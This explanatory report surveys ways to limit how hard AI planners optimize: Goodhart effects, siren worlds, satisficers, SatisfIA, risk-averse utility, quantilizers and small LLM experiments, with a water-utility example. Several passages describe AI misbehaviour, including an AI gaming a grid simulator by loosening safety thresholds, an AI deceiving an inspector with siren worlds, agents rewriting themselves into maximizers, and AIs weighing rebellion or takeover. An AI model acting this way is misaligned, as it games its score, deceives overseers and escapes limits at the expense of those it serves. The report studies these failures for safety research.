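# Limiting how hard an AI searches for plans so that its proposals stay close to human ones

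## Why limit how hard an AI searches for plans

In many schemes for using advanced AI safely, the AI acts as an adviser. A person states a goal, the AI proposes candidate plans, and the person accepts one or rejects them all. The part of the system that produces the candidates, called the plan generator, ranks them by a proxy score, which is a measurable quantity such as forecast savings or the rating a reviewer would probably give. The score stands in for a plan's true value, which is how good the plan would be by the standards of the people it ought to serve. Nobody can write those standards down in full, so the score will differ from the true value for some plans.

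Even when a person can veto an AI's plans, a wide enough search can find plans that score well because the scoring method overrates them, or that the reviewer approves by mistake. Better scoring and better reviewers help, up to a point. Another remedy is to limit the search instead, so that the AI's proposals stay close to ones a person might have made.

### Errors gather at the top of a ranking

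In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. This is known as Goodhart's law, as is the version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough to check by hand. A generator has three possible outputs, labeled here as plans A, B and C. The score combines true value (weight 0.6) with an irrelevant quality that the scorer happens to reward (weight 0.4).

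| Plan | How often it turns up unprompted | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Plan C has the least of what people want and a great deal of the irrelevant quality. It is also rare, so anyone who tested the score on ordinary proposals would be reassured. When plans are weighted by how often they turn up, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.88. A plan drawn at random has an expected true value of 0.74, but a generator that always takes the top score returns plan C, whose true value is 0.4.

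*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, traces this effect to ordinary noise, so it can happen even when nothing in the selection aims at errors. Suppose someone must choose among ten actions. Five are really worth $10 each, and estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of $100. Although no estimate is biased, choosing the action with the highest estimate will lead to a loss about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate usually comes from the noisier group. A longer list of options makes the problem worse.

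Where the error is well-behaved noise, the top-scoring option will disappoint but will still be the best bet available, so the error is no reason to pick a lower-scoring one. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this the regressional form of the effect and consider it unavoidable. The extremal form, in which selection pushes into a region where the old relation between score and value fails, is the one that gives a reason to search less hard. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately in ordinary weather but too low in winds beyond its design limits, so a rule that predicts damage from its readings will be wrong in the storms that matter most. (They also list a causal form, in which an intervention by the person doing the measuring breaks the relation, and an adversarial form, in which another agent with different aims breaks it.) *Embedded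 Agency* (2019) points out that the extremal failure may not show at all under weak selection, so a long record of good results is poor evidence about what stronger selection will bring.

The harm from selecting hard for a high score also depends on how often huge errors occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical blog post, treats the score as true value plus an independent error. If huge errors are very rare, as they are under a bell curve, selecting harder keeps raising the expected true value. If they are common enough, and sufficiently more common than hugely valuable plans, expected true value can rise at first and then fall back to that of a randomly chosen plan. In the same kind of model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds cases in which score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

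Independence is a strong assumption. One reader of the blog post objected that a proposal full of superhumanly clever manipulation is nothing like a sample of random noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and find that dependence does not change the conclusion when huge errors and hugely valuable plans are both very rare. That result is unlikely to cover every kind of dependence. A commenter on the post describes a case where the score is exact for very good and very bad plans but very noisy for middling ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to lucky middling plans, even though the noise follows a bell curve.

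A plan whose true value is only average wastes the effort of searching, but it is hardly a disaster. A disaster requires the AI's score to be high where true value is lowest, and a small mistake can be enough to cause that. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that controls a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The AI gives the first three the same values but values the collision at 1.0. With enough optimizing power, it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world no test of agreement over most cases, however strict, excludes every such set of values, because a spike at the worst state can always be made thin enough to pass. The theorem doesn't estimate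 how often training would produce such a spike, and Cross and colleagues concede that the one in their proof is not a particularly natural thing to find.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar argument about errors by the person who chooses a plan, rather than errors in the score. He imagined an evil AI that can only choose which designs for future worlds to show an inspector, and must honestly carry out any design the inspector approves. The inspector can use their own values, follow-up questions, summary statistics and any clever checks people can think of, but all of these together are far simpler than a whole future. So the AI can design what Armstrong called a siren world, which passes every check but hides enormous suffering in the parts the checks don't cover.

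Armstrong then removed the AI from the thought experiment. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds by the same criteria will eventually find it. Outright deception may be rare, since a siren world needs both the suffering and the machinery to conceal it. Armstrong thought a marketing world was more likely to win. Such a world hides no deliberate evil, and it ranks first because it is optimized for passing inspection. People in a really good world do not spend their days displaying their happiness to possible observers. He compared two superintelligences, one with a population of independently happy people whom it does not compel, and the other with lifelike puppets. The puppets will score better on any scale that an outside observer can read. Adding another layer of checks only changes which tests the winning world has to pass.

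Armstrong proposed two ways to search less. One was to choose at random among all the worlds that the inspector would call really great, where siren and marketing worlds would be heavily outnumbered. The other was to rank only a limited number of random worlds. A sample of a thousand would almost certainly contain no siren worlds, but no good ones either. Finding good ones might take a trillion or more, and a larger sample raises the chance of including a siren world along with the quality of the best world found. In the discussion that followed, he gave figures for the difference in frequency he hoped to exploit. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, then a sample of 10^102 worlds should contain about a hundred acceptable ones and almost surely no siren or marketing worlds.

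Several commenters raised an objection that applies to every method of this sort. Armstrong had shown that the world with the highest score is probably not the best world, but not that it is worse than a random world with a somewhat lower score. Lowering the threshold lets in both better and worse worlds, and if the criteria are the best available guide to true value, picking from the top of the ranking is still the best choice. One commenter was "kinda horrified" at fixes that amount to doing the wrong thing less effectively.

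Armstrong answered that appearances and substance compete for the same resources, just as the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. That is plausible for plans that draw on a fixed budget, but it is an extra assumption. A later post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, acknowledges this with some algebra. Write U for the score and V for true value, and suppose that V falls behind as U rises. Then define different values, V′ = 2U − V, which equal U wherever V does and exceed U wherever V falls short of it. Someone who held the values V′ would welcome hard optimization of U. Commenters replied that V′ has the score built into it, so the comparison is unfair, and that two quantities that merely happened to move together in ordinary conditions have no reason to keep doing so in extreme ones. This reply seems right, but it explains only why the link between score and true value should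 weaken, and a weaker link does not by itself push true value below average.

One of the original objectors proposed a more useful fix, which is to weight the random choice of worlds by how plausible it is that people would bring each one about. People work towards things they want, so plausible worlds contain a lot of information about human preferences, including preferences the criteria leave out. Searching for the highest score throws that information away. On this view, a lower threshold does little by itself, and the benefit comes from the pool of options the search stays close to.

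### Mild optimization

In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asked how to build a very capable AI that can paint cars pink on request without turning everything within its reach into pink cars. He and others call one part of the answer mild optimization. A mildly optimizing AI that is asked to paint one car pink stops once it has painted that car.

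Capping an AI's reward does not make it a mild optimizer. If an AI gets a reward of 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a second pink car adds no reward. But the AI can never be quite certain that the first car is pink, so it still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. Spare cars, guards for the cars and backup paint factories all raise that chance slightly. An optimizer is mild when it has no incentive to pursue such small gains.

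Low impact is a different property from mild optimization. Arbital's *Low impact* defines a low-impact agent as one that tries to avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, enchanted brooms multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full; a low-impact agent would fill it with as few side effects as possible. Designers usually pursue low impact by subtracting an impact penalty from the task score. This changes the AI's goal without limiting how hard it searches. The AI may still search with all its power for plans that score as low-impact, and that search can exploit any flaw in the impact measure. A mild optimizer may instead settle on an easy plan that happens to have huge side effects, so an AI with both properties would be safer than an AI with only one. Mildness also needs a definition, and Arbital warns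 that a search may exploit a loophole in that definition as readily as a flaw in the score.

### Measuring how far a search has moved

One way to define mildness precisely is by how far selecting plans by score moves the choice away from what people would have proposed. The starting point for this comparison is the base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability, usually how likely a person would be to propose it. In the table above, the base distribution is 49, 49 and 2 percent.

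A plan's density ratio is its probability under the limited generator divided by its probability under the base distribution. A generator that always returns plan C raises C's probability from 0.02 to 1, so C's density ratio is 50. KL divergence measures how far the generator departs from the base distribution across all plans. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the plans the generator produces. This generator produces only C, so its KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 50, about 3.9.

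A generator that searches less hard could discard plan B, the lowest-scoring, and draw from A and C in their original proportions. It returns A 96 percent of the time and C 4 percent. Both density ratios are 1/0.51, or about 1.96, and the KL divergence is about 0.67. The expected true value is 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a random draw, and is more than double the true value of the top-scoring plan. The gain depends on C being rare in the base distribution. If people often proposed C, a generator that stayed close to human proposals would often propose it too.

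The two measures can also give conflicting results. If a generator raises the probability of C from 2 to 10 percent and shrinks A and B in proportion, its KL divergence is only 0.08, but the worst plan is five times as likely.

A moderate amount of pressure can beat both extremes outside this table too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect score for outcomes. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one acting at random unless the score carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. But if a penalty on KL divergence keeps the agent near a harmless starting policy, there is always some imperfect score and some level of pressure that improve on that policy. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The law establishes that a good setting exists, but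 not how to find it. The result that capable agents do worse than random also assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others, which is a harsher condition than most real settings impose.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on having fewer outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that does not serve, or harms, the goal the score is meant to measure.

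### A water utility asks for plans

A simpler utility function is enough to compare the limits. Suppose a water company asks an AI for plans to reduce the cost of leakage, and each plan's score is its forecast saving. The base distribution covers the plans the company's own engineers might write, such as replacing old mains, installing acoustic sensors or lowering the pressure at night, each weighted by how likely they would be to write it. One in 10,000 of these plans is disastrous. For example, an engineer might propose lowering the pressure so far that dirty groundwater seeps in through cracks in the pipes. The forecast saving from that plan is large, because low pressure does reduce leakage. Suppose also that all the disastrous plans are like this one and score in the top 1 percent.

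Under these assumptions, a plan drawn at random from those the engineers tend to propose has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being disastrous. Among the top 1 percent of plans by score, 1 in 100 is disastrous. The assumptions don't determine whether the highest-scoring plan is disastrous, so an AI that always returns that plan may return a disastrous one every time. The manager who receives it would see a large saving and a credible forecast.

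Four kinds of limit could restrict that search before a plan reaches the manager. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold instead of looking for the best one. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the ranking, such as the best 1 percent, with probabilities proportional to the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling draws a fixed number of candidates from a base model and keeps the highest-scoring one, while a related method trains the generator on the score but penalizes KL divergence from that model. Limits on horizon and scope restrict how far in the future a consequence can be and still count in a plan's favour, and how much of the world the plan may affect.

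## Stopping at a plan that is good enough

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in papers published in 1955 and 1956 to explain how people and animals choose when they have little time, information or ability to calculate. Someone selling a house cannot compare every future offer, so the seller sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this standard an aspiration level. He expected it to rise when good options are easy to find and to fall when they aren't.

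Simon's seller stops early because searching takes time and effort. An AI may need so little of either that it has no such reason to stop, so its designers would have to build one in. To do that, they need an exact definition of "good enough", and different definitions lead to different plans.

### A cap, a threshold and a fixed order

Suppose the water company wants to save $2 million a year on leakage, and an AI is considering four plans. The table lists them in the order an engineer would probably think of them.

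| Plan | Chance of saving $2 million |
|---|---|
| Repair leaks as customers report them | 0.60 |
| Install acoustic sensors | 0.96 |
| Install sensors and replace the oldest mains | 0.999 |
| Cut the pressure so far that dirty groundwater seeps in | 0.9999 |

A capped utility function gives no credit for exceeding the target. Here, utility is 1 if the company saves at least $2 million and 0 if it doesn't, so a plan's expected utility is its chance of reaching the target. As with the pink car, the agent still prefers the plan most likely to succeed, and it chooses the disastrous pressure cut because that would succeed nine more times in 10,000 attempts. In a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong remarked that an agent with such a capped goal might obsessively count the paperclips it has already made.

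A designer could subtract a penalty for effort from the agent's utility. That would stop the agent from buying spare equipment for a tiny gain in certainty. It wouldn't help the water company, because turning down a valve takes less effort than replacing a main.

A threshold on expected utility removes the incentive to keep improving the plan. If the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, for example, it may stop at the sensors. But the pressure cut passes too, and the rule doesn't rank one passing plan above another. If the agent has already ranked all the plans, returning the top one is as easy as returning any other. Armstrong suggests one way to decide, which is to choose at random among all acceptable worlds.

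If utility isn't capped, a threshold can also allow strange gambles. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined an agent that accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine paperclips. A plan with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected total of ten, so it passes, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that maximizes a utility capped at nine paperclips would reject the gamble and make nine.

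Simon's house seller instead examines options in a fixed order and takes the first that passes. With the same threshold of 0.95, an agent following this rule down the table rejects the repairs, accepts the sensors and never considers the pressure cut. Of the three rules, only this one reliably returns the sensors, and it does so because the ordinary plans come first. If the agent started at the bottom of the table, it would return the pressure cut.

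The height of the threshold also matters. At 0.9995, only the pressure cut passes, so changing the search order cannot avoid it. A high threshold leaves only unusual plans, so an agent that fails to find an ordinary one should return nothing or lower its threshold, as with Simon's falling aspiration level.

### How a satisficer might turn into a maximizer

Armstrong's post is about an agent that uses a threshold on expected utility and can rewrite its own code. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers, it follows that

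E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

where U is the utility and E its expected value. Now suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold. It could carry the strategy out, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the work to its new self. If rewriting itself is simple, that may be the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers write extremely good rules against every variant of this trick.

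The inequality shows only that a satisficer may convert. Several readers pointed out that a satisficer gains nothing by converting if it already expects to meet its threshold. One of them, BruceyB, described a game in which conversion is the only acceptable choice. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the nine and get ten, for an expected total of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

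Sally has to become a maximizer only because she chooses one move at a time. If she could settle her whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the nine paperclips and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She would act like a maximizer in this game, but in games where several strategies met her threshold, she could still choose among them by whatever rule she used before. The example also works only for thresholds above 8.5 and up to 9. At 8.5 or below, Sally can stay as she is, and above 9, becoming a maximizer doesn't help.

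Another reader objected that Armstrong had built the result into his definition. His satisficer has a utility function in which more paperclips are always better, plus a separate rule that makes it stop early. An agent that can rewrite itself has reason to drop such a rule. If the utility function instead treated nine paperclips as being as good as ten, Sally's expected utility would be 8.5 whether or not she converted. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximizer with a capped utility function. The two agreed that their remaining dispute was about words, and that both kinds of satisficer are maximizers or soon become them.

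An agent could be required to get enough of several things at once, so that it doesn't ruin some by maximizing another. Armstrong showed that such an agent is still a satisficer with a single goal. If it needs more than N₁ of one thing and N₂ of another, it can require the expected value of the smaller surplus, min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂), to be above zero. The reader who had raised the idea replied that a longer list would still make it harder to neglect whatever the list leaves out, because many good things occur together. That is plausible for the water company. A generator that must also keep up the pressure at fire hydrants would have to reject the pressure cut, even if nobody had mentioned groundwater. But a longer list would not protect against a plan whose harm is unrelated to anything on it.

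An agent that cannot change its own code may still build a maximizer. Several readers thought this was the more serious problem, because the new machine could keep working long after the satisficer had reached its target. The water company's generator might propose an automatic controller that adjusts every valve to minimize leakage. This is ordinary engineering that would easily pass the threshold, and a manager might well approve it. The controller would then find the plan to cut pressure, even though the generator never proposed it.

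More generally, satisficing is not reflectively stable. A way of choosing is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would keep it and would build only successors that share it. A satisficer can accept a maximizer's way of choosing as readily as its own. Quantilizers are less prone to delegating to maximizers. Requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold in future does not solve the problem. Armstrong tried to design such an agent and found that it would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, since its expectations could not fall without new information.

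### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

A satisficer can become a maximizer and still meet its threshold, because the threshold has no upper limit. In a 2017 post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong considered agents whose expected utility must fall within a band. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, one is removed at random, and the agent picks from the other two. Its expected utility must be between 4 and 6. A maximizer would get 10 unless that action was removed, in which case it would get 5. That averages about 8.3, so the agent would miss its target by becoming a maximizer. It can instead take the 5 whenever that is available and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10, which gives an average of 5.

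This removes one reason to convert, but it doesn't make the agent's plans mild. Armstrong acknowledged that the agent could still mix an extreme plan with a useless one in whatever proportion gives the right average. It might also manage its own beliefs. For example, if it needs to assign a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 to some claim and already does, it has a reason not to watch a video that would settle the matter. Armstrong called the design highly unstable because the agent will often rewrite itself into something else, though not necessarily a maximizer. If the available actions were worth 0, 4 and 11, the agent would have a reason to change itself, because it misses the band whenever it has to choose between 0 and 4.

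SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has turned the idea of a target into a working algorithm. Its agents pursue what the project calls aspirations. In the simplest case, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. It starts with a model that predicts the results of its actions, and works backwards through the model to find the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from every situation. At each step it then does the following:

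1. It picks two actions, one expected to reach the target or fall short of it, and the other expected to reach or exceed it.
2. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
3. When it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range that it can now reach.

If the model is correct and the original target lies within reach, the expected total will equal the target exactly.

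In one of the project's examples, an agent shops for apples. It can walk to a market, which always works, or take a bus, which gets it there two times in three and otherwise leaves it with nothing. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose the target is three. Walking there and buying three meets it. But the agent may also take the bus, because that can yield between two and four apples on average, and three is halfway between. If it arrives, it can get from three to six, so it aims for the new halfway point, 4.5, by tossing a coin between three and six. It therefore comes home with none, three or six apples, each with a probability of one third, which still averages three.

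The guarantee therefore covers only the average. In a more alarming example from the SatisfIA team, people ask an agent to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet that target, in expectation, by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA's algorithm avoids this by preferring intermediate actions, and the team regards the freedom to do so as the main benefit of aspirations. Usually only one policy, or very few, will maximize a score, but many more will hit a moderate target, so a designer can choose among them based on safety.

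Choosing well among them was difficult. In another example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. Under a safety rule that favored keeping its target away from the limits of what it could still achieve, it harvested the maximum on the first two days. Under a rule against extreme daily harvests, it put the work off for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on each of the last two days of the week. Adding the two rules' penalties together still led it to harvest six apples on the first day. The project attributes these results to the rules covering only one step ahead, and has proposed others that take later steps into account.

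*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. The water company could ask for savings, pressure and water quality that each fall within a set range on average. A range for pressure would rule out a plan that always cuts pressure too far, but not one that cuts it on some days and raises it on others.

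Both guarantees assume an accurate model of the world. SatisfIA also assumes that people have written the decision rule by hand and kept it separate from anything the system learns, which rules out today's language models as they stand. It also leaves delegation unsolved, so an agent that never maximizes anything might still cause something else to do so. The project considered a rule against this beyond its scope.

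### Risk-averse AI

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest using a capped utility function's sensitivity to small differences in probability as a safety measure. They would train AIs so that each extra dollar, or unit of any other resource, matters less to them than the one before. The aim is to make an AI with bad goals prefer a likely small payment to a less likely takeover of the world, rather than to make its plans mild.

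They recommend the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility stays below 1 however rich the AI becomes. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. Rebelling then has an expected utility of at most 0.5, even if success would bring it the whole universe. Suppose also that it gives people only a 51% chance of honoring a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It will cooperate if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, which takes about $394, whereas an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand most of the universe. If the first AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day.

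Thornley and MacAskill accept that the cap also prevents their scheme from restraining an AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed. If the AI thinks a rebellion has a 0.9999 chance of success and a promised payment has a 0.999 chance of arriving, no payment is large enough. They hope to make deals with less powerful AIs first, paying them for safety research and for revealing any bad goals. One reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that such deals would prevent early rebellions whose failure might have served as a warning, so the first AI to rebel would be one nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI paid to provide evidence of its bad goals would give a similar warning without the damage.

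Unlike a satisficer, this agent has no obvious reason to change how it chooses. It already maximizes expected utility, so becoming neutral about risk would only lead it to choices it currently considers worse. Thornley and MacAskill add that its preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, which protects it from the usual series of trades that leave an inconsistent agent with a sure loss. It also has no reason to accept a long run of independent gambles if it dislikes each one alone. However, a real AI could only approximate such preferences.

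Too much risk aversion also causes problems. An AI that disliked risk more strongly might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. An AI that cared about human welfare and was equally risk-averse about it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare, and prefer to combine it with obedience to instructions and rules.

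Experiments can test whether training can produce such an AI. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote twelve versions of a short first-person description of a risk-averse character, including the formula above. They gave the description to one copy of a language model and trained a second copy, which never saw it, to respond in the same way. The training used 960 open-ended situations, none of which offered a choice between two options with stated probabilities. They did this with two Qwen models and two Gemma models.

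The tests did offer such choices. In one, a model with $70,000 in the bank must choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and loses its $70,000 if either gamble fails. The right answer under the target formula is the smaller prize, because losing everything is so bad that only the chance of it matters, though most people would find the larger prize tempting. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, averaged over four kinds of test. Models trained directly on questions in the original format did so 46% to 57% of the time. With Gemma, however, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, and turned down every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All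 four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards.

A 95% success rate on hypothetical gambles would be a weak safeguard for an AI with many chances to rebel. Nobody can safely test a model on a real opportunity to take over the world, so the proposal works only if a preference learned from small or imaginary stakes still holds when the stakes are enormous.

### Whether language models stop when they should

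Language models can recognize that a target has been met, but two experiments suggest that the way the target is included in their task matters. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to goals that compete with one another. Its method, SITAlign, makes a model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmlessness score above a threshold. Without changing the model, it takes ten candidates for the next word or piece of a word at each step, estimates how an answer continuing from each would score, and adjusts the candidates' probabilities.

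In a preliminary check, harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 rated over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more as harmless. This motivated the threshold, because it suggested that raising scores above −12 would achieve little. In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximized a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. The other method did better on harmlessness, as one would expect.

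This is good evidence that a threshold can save effort on a secondary goal, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the method still maximizes helpfulness. The answers in the preliminary check were ordinary, and selecting harder for helpfulness might favour the minority of harmful answers that pass the threshold. The paper leaves open whether thresholds reduce over-optimization of a score.

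Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether models can hold a quantity at a target, as a body holds its temperature. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, ten trials of 100 steps on each of several tasks. After every step, the model saw its current readings and a reward, which fell if a quantity was too far above or below its target. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities they often pushed one far beyond its target, usually after a period of doing well.

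In one trial, GPT-4o mini began adding five more units at each step than at the step before. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. In a related task that rewarded balancing two harvests, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it put everything into one harvest and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint that balance mattered helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually didn't recover once they had started to fail in this way, though some trials went well to the end.

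Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models are still biased towards maximizing a single goal without limit. A simpler explanation they offer is that a model tends to continue the pattern of its own recent actions. This explains a sequence rising by exactly five each time at least as well as the first explanation does, since those additions lowered the reward. The results show that a model given a clear upper limit can obey it for dozens of steps and then run far past it. It's unclear how common the problem is now, because they published examples instead of overall failure rates and much stronger models have appeared since.

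## Sampling from the best share of human-like plans

A threshold doesn't determine which of the passing plans an AI should return. Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for choosing among them in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 workshop paper. Taylor was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The score steers the agent towards plans that work, and the base distribution keeps it close to plans that people would make.

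### How a quantilizer chooses

A q-quantilizer needs a score, a base distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works in three steps:

1. Rank all the plans by score.
2. Starting from the top, keep plans until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q.
3. Pick one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If including the last plan in full would take the total probability past q, the quantilizer counts only enough of that plan's probability to reach q. At q = 1, it keeps every plan and imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to plans people might propose.

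Plans A, B and C from the first table in this report illustrate an intermediate case. Plan C has the highest score and the lowest true value, and people propose it 2 percent of the time. At q = 0.1, plan C contributes 0.02 of the required 0.1 and plan A the other 0.08, so the quantilizer returns C one time in five.

| q | Chance of plan C | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
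| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The expected score never falls as q gets smaller, but the true value rises and then drops. Below q = 0.0625 the quantilizer does worse than a random draw. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance even as the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

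### Why hidden costs grow at most 1/q times

Write P(x) for the probability of plan x under the base distribution and Q(x) for its probability under the quantilizer. The kept plans have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. Dropped plans get a probability of 0, and a partly counted plan gets less than its full share. For every plan, therefore,

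Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q.

In other words, no plan's density ratio exceeds 1/q. Now let c(x) be the hidden cost of plan x, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The inequality holds for every nonnegative cost function, so nobody has to know the hidden costs.

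The guarantee requires trust in the base distribution as a whole, but not in each plan. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The picked apple is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has inspected it.

The random choice is essential. An AI that always returned the plan at the 95th percentile would also avoid the top of the ranking, but it might raise that plan's probability from one in a million to 1. If the plan were bad, the AI would return it every time.

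### One plan for the water company

In the water company's case, 1 in 10,000 of the engineers' plans is disastrous, and all the disastrous plans score in the top 1 percent. If a disaster counts as a cost of 1 and everything else as 0, the bound on cost becomes a bound on the chance of disaster. To compare that risk with the benefits, suppose also that a disaster costs $200 million and that the average forecast saving rises by $1 million for each tenfold cut in q.

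| q | Chance of disaster | Average forecast saving | Expected cost of disaster | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | $0.02 million | $0.48 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million | $0.2 million | $1.3 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $2.5 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.0001 | up to 1 | $4.5 million | up to $200 million | as low as −$195.5 million |

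At q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is as high as the bound allows, because the quantilizer keeps every disastrous plan and drops only harmless ones. At q = 0.0001, the bound is 1, so it gives no protection, and if the disastrous plans outrank all the others, the quantilizer returns only disastrous plans.

These figures are for a single plan, and a company runs the risk each time it asks for another. They also assume the engineers' habits are known, although obtaining a base distribution is itself a hard problem.

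### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of any method of choosing plans that keeps the expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible cost function.

The proof considers a cost function that assigns a cost of 1 to a single plan and 0 to the rest. To stay within the limit for that function, a rule can make that plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. The same holds for every other plan, so the requirement amounts to a cap on each plan's probability. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it fills the top-scoring plan up to its cap, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

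The theorem assumes that designers know nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative and that its average under the base distribution is tolerable. Designers who know more can do better by forbidding the harms they know about and using quantilizing to limit the ones they didn't think to forbid. For example, if the water company's engineers know the lowest safe pressure, they can forbid any plan that goes below it, which removes the disasters in the table at every value of q.

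### When unmeasured effects can be good as well as bad

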